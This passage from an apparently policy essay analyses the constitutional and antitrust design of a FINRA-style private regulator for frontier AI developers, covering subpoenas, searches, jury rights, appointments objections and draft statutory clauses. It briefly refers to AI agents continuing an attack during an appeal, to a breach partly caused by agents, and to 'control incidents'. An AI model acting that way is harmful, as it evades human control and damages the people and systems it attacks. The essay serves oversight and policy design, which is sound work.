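Even without a subpoena, a court might treat the body as part of the government. Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors could not then use an interview that the body had obtained by threatening someone's job. The statute should bar such use whether or not a court takes that view, which is a stricter rule than the judge's private review proposed earlier for protected material. To make a witness answer despite the privilege against self-incrimination, the statute would also have to bar evidence that prosecutors found through the interview. The case against Oliver North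 collapsed because of this requirement, so the body should ask the Justice Department before it compels testimony from anyone who may face charges.

The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, also applies only to the government and those working for it. Private searches can be extensive. In the horseracing cases, one horsewoman said the Authority's investigators questioned her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. They could do this because everyone who takes part in a covered race agrees to the Authority's rules. According to FBT Gibbons, courts have let several people challenge the system, and it remains unclear whether such consent is voluntary.

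AI companies that must join the body to stay in business could make the same argument about a search of their servers. The best protection is a chance to object before any penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must get this chance, before a neutral decision-maker, when police ask to see their guest registers. In the sample demand to OpenAI, one of the body's own governors ruled on objections, but for on-site searches the company should be able to take its objection to a judge.

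### Publishing

A report binds nobody, so the private nondelegation doctrine is less likely to block its publication than to block the body's other actions. A report could still badly damage a company, though. Boustead Securities, a brokerage that sued FINRA in April 2026, complains that a public accusation from FINRA can cut off a firm's access to the market before the SEC is involved, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026). An AI developer could make a similar complaint if customers left after a report blamed its managers. The company's chance to comment before publication and advance notice to the supervisor would both help the body answer that complaint.

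Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses a trade secret it had promised to protect. The statute should therefore specify from the start when the body may publish confidential information, so that no company can claim it relied on a promise of complete secrecy.

### Punishing and the right to a jury

After *Alpine*, the body should not expel a member before the supervisor has reviewed the case. An automatic stay, which delays a penalty until the appeal is over, also suits fines and suspended licences. Delaying an order to stop a test would be dangerous, because agents could continue an attack during the appeal. The supervisor should sign such orders itself, on the body's recommendation, and give the company a hearing within days. The private nondelegation doctrine would not then apply, since a government official would have made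 the decision. This is safer than the proposal in earlier sections to let the body's governors stop internal tests on their own.

The Constitution may require a jury trial before an AI supervisor can impose large fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone the SEC seeks to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial in federal court. The ruling might not cover every fine from an AI supervisor. The Court distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, on the ground that those rules had no equivalent in common law. A fine for breaking a rule about pausing agents after an alarm might likewise not require a jury, but a fine for lying to investigators might, because it resembles a penalty for fraud.

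Courts have not settled whether the right to a jury trial applies to a private body's fines. Howell ruled that Alpine had to take its jury claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). A broker named Smith made a similar claim in the Sixth Circuit, but FINRA won on procedural grounds in March, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*.

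Under the cautious design, the body would impose only modest fines, and the supervisor would sue for large ones in federal court, where the company could ask for a jury. A daily fine of 5% of revenue could then take years to collect. Stopping the activity under investigation would remain the faster way to make a company cooperate.

### The Washington Legal Foundation's argument

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free markets, thinks FINRA itself is unconstitutional. It argued this in a brief of 22 July supporting William Kielczewski, whom FINRA had disciplined. Its lawyer, Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, concludes that an AI version would be unconstitutional for the same reason. The argument has five steps:

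1. Only properly appointed officers may exercise significant executive power. The Senate confirms the most senior ones, and Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint the rest.
2. The president must be able to remove these officers. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies.
3. FINRA exercises executive power. It investigates violations of federal law and can end a broker's career, and the SEC can rewrite its rules, so it is private only in name.
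4. No historical exception applies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as special because American central banking is older than the Constitution. Congress made nearly all brokers join an SRO only in 1983.
5. Nobody has appointed FINRA's officials in the required way, so its orders are void. Otherwise, Congress could rebuild any independent agency as a nonprofit corporation.

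The third step is the most vulnerable. The foundation treats the SEC's control over FINRA's rules as a sign that FINRA is part of the government, but the private nondelegation doctrine requires that control. If the foundation is right, a private regulator would be unconstitutional whether its supervisor was strong or weak.

The courts have so far avoided this result by asking who created and controls the organisation. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by a special law for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The racing Authority incorporated itself in Delaware and chooses its own board, so Duncan considers it private. Howell reached the same conclusion about FINRA.

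The foundation's position has some support. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that courts should look at the power a person holds and ignore the organisation's label. Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit has described FINRA's hearing officers as "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges whom the Supreme Court considers government officers. PIABA (2023), an association of lawyers who represent investors, replies that the hearing officers have no significant independent power to decide. When the foundation filed its brief, the D.C. Circuit had not yet scheduled arguments in Kielczewski's case.

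A drafter can prepare for either outcome. Recognising the Frontier Model Forum, as Thomas suggests, would help the body count as private under the *Lebron* test, because companies founded the Forum without the government. He also mentions creating a new corporation whose first governors Congress would name in the statute. That corporation would look more like Amtrak, which *Lebron* treated as part of the government for First Amendment purposes.

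As a fallback, the statute could also have the head of the supervising agency appoint the body's governors and hearing officers if a court ruled that the body was governmental, as the SEC appoints the board of the audit regulator PCAOB. The president could then control the governors through the agency, and the body would lose much of its independence, which is Thomas's main reason for making it private. But its investigations could continue while Congress decided what to do.

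### The Cato Institute's argument

The Cato Institute's *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) raises a more practical objection to an AI body. If a company needed the body's approval to release a model, one decision could cost the company billions of dollars. Congress can give a private body that much power only under close government supervision, which brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

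Frazier supports the last step with FINRA's history. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the government to keep its power to intervene in reserve and hoped it would never have to use it. In 1975, after the exchanges had regulated themselves poorly, Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and penalties. Frazier expects an AI body to effectively become a federal agency in the same way.

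He would therefore split the work among several private evaluators, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. An evaluator for cyber risks could report to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the health department. The agency would either make coercive decisions itself or promptly review them before they took effect.

He is right that investigating, making rules and punishing need different degrees of supervision, but splitting the body by subject would work less well for incidents. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, but its causes probably included the agents' training, the design of a test and managers' decisions. Several evaluators could argue for weeks over who should lead. It would be better to keep one investigating body and divide the powers between it and its supervisor.

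Frazier's warning about delay is fair, but fixed deadlines can limit the delay. He recommends them himself, along with a designated federal court for the most serious cases and interim safeguards that let a company keep using a model during an appeal.

### Which safeguards courts have accepted

| Safeguard | Response of the courts so far |
|---|---|
| The supervisor approves rules and can rewrite them | The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits accepted this for horseracing |
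| The supervisor reviews sanctions afresh | Enough for the Sixth Circuit when combined with control over the rules; too late for the Fifth |
| An expulsion waits for the supervisor's review | The D.C. Circuit required this of FINRA in a preliminary ruling |
| The supervisor writes rules to restrain investigators | The Sixth Circuit accepted this; the Fifth did not |
| The supervisor can enforce the rules itself and remove governors | The Fifth Circuit treated this as an important difference between FINRA and the racing Authority, without ruling on FINRA |
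| The body is privately founded and chooses its own board | The Fifth Circuit and Howell accepted this as an answer to the appointments objection |

Congress should draft the statute to satisfy the strictest court, the Fifth Circuit, because a company with offices in Texas could probably sue there. A Supreme Court decision in the horseracing cases could change several of these answers.

### What could begin without a statute

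Joseph Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that the body should start as a voluntary organisation, because compulsory membership makes the constitutional questions serious. Developers could sign contracts promising to keep logs, answer investigators and accept an arbitrator's decisions. Investigators whose power came only from these contracts would not exercise government power.

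A contract would bind only the companies that signed it. A member could resign to avoid investigators' questions, so its duties should continue for perhaps two years after it leaves, covering anything that happened while it was a member. Courts refuse to enforce a contractual payment meant as a punishment, so a daily fine of 5% of revenue would probably fail. The body could not override privacy law, keep its interviews out of a lawsuit, or force a victim or cloud host to answer questions.

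The government could also use its purchasing to put pressure on developers. Thomas suggests that it buy AI only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI, the Commerce Department unit since renamed CAISSI. The contracts could also require suppliers to preserve evidence and admit investigators after an incident. These terms wouldn't bind developers that don't sell to the government. They might not cover a supplier's unreleased models either, because contract terms normally have to relate to what the government is buying.

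### Antitrust and the Defense Production Act

Developers that set up a body without an act of Congress would risk antitrust suits, in which a losing defendant pays triple damages. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law. A voluntary AI body would face the same risk if it told its members to stop dealing with a developer that refused to hand over its logs.

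Setting technical standards can also expose members to antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. Sharing the facts of an incident is much safer, as long as members leave out prices and launch plans. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis proposed would be the riskiest step, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

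Thomas's stopgap, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, would reduce this risk. The agreement has to serve national defence, and the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve that purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. But a voluntary agreement can't make a developer join, stay or answer questions, and it provides no subpoena power and no privilege for interviews.

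### The clauses of a statute

The table assumes a privately founded body and a supervisor strong enough to satisfy the Fifth Circuit. Each model is the closest available, but none covers everything in its row.

| Clause | Power | Limit | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Companies above a threshold must join before they train or use a frontier model | The supervisor sets the threshold, and startups can comment on it | Securities Exchange Act, for brokers |
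| Governors | The body chooses its own board, with an independent majority | The supervisor can remove a governor for cause, and appoints the board if a court rules that the body is governmental | FINRA; PCAOB for the fallback |
| Reporting | Members report control incidents and near misses, including those in tests and internal use | Minor events go in batches | New York's RAISE Act, for the 72-hour deadline |
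| Preservation | Members keep logs, model weights and test environments after an incident without waiting for an order | The duty ends with the case and any appeals | The SEC's record-keeping rules for brokers |
| Demands | Investigators can require records, testimony and access to models | Each demand has to relate to a known incident, and the supervisor has 24 hours to block it | PCAOB, section 105(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act; Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act for models |
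| Third-party subpoenas | The supervisor can compel cloud hosts, evaluators and former staff | The supervisor decides on each subpoena, and a court enforces it | The SEC's subpoenas for the PCAOB |
| Confidentiality | Reports to the body, interviews and draft analysis stay out of civil lawsuits | Courts can still obtain original records, and prosecutors cannot use a compelled interview against the witness | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act |
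| Publication | The body publishes facts, causes and the company's comments | It may redact only fixed categories, and the company gets notice before a trade secret appears | NTSB |
| Rulemaking | The body proposes rules, and the supervisor approves, rejects or rewrites them | No rule takes effect merely because a deadline has passed | HISA, 15 U.S. Code, section 3053 |
| Sanctions | The body imposes corrective plans and modest fines; the supervisor suspends models and sues for large fines | Penalties wait for review unless the supervisor finds an immediate danger | FINRA's rules after *Alpine* |
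| Appeals | The supervisor reviews each sanction afresh, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court | The supervisor has a fixed deadline to decide | HISA, 15 U.S. Code, section 3058 |
| Antitrust exception | Members can share incident information and coordinate on safety | The exception covers only conduct the supervisor has approved, and never prices or wages | Defense Production Act, section 708 |
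| State and foreign law | One incident report satisfies federal and state duties, and the body can exchange evidence with foreign regulators | States can still prosecute crimes and protect consumers, and European privacy law still applies to data from Europe | HISA for national rules; FINRA's agreements with foreign regulators |
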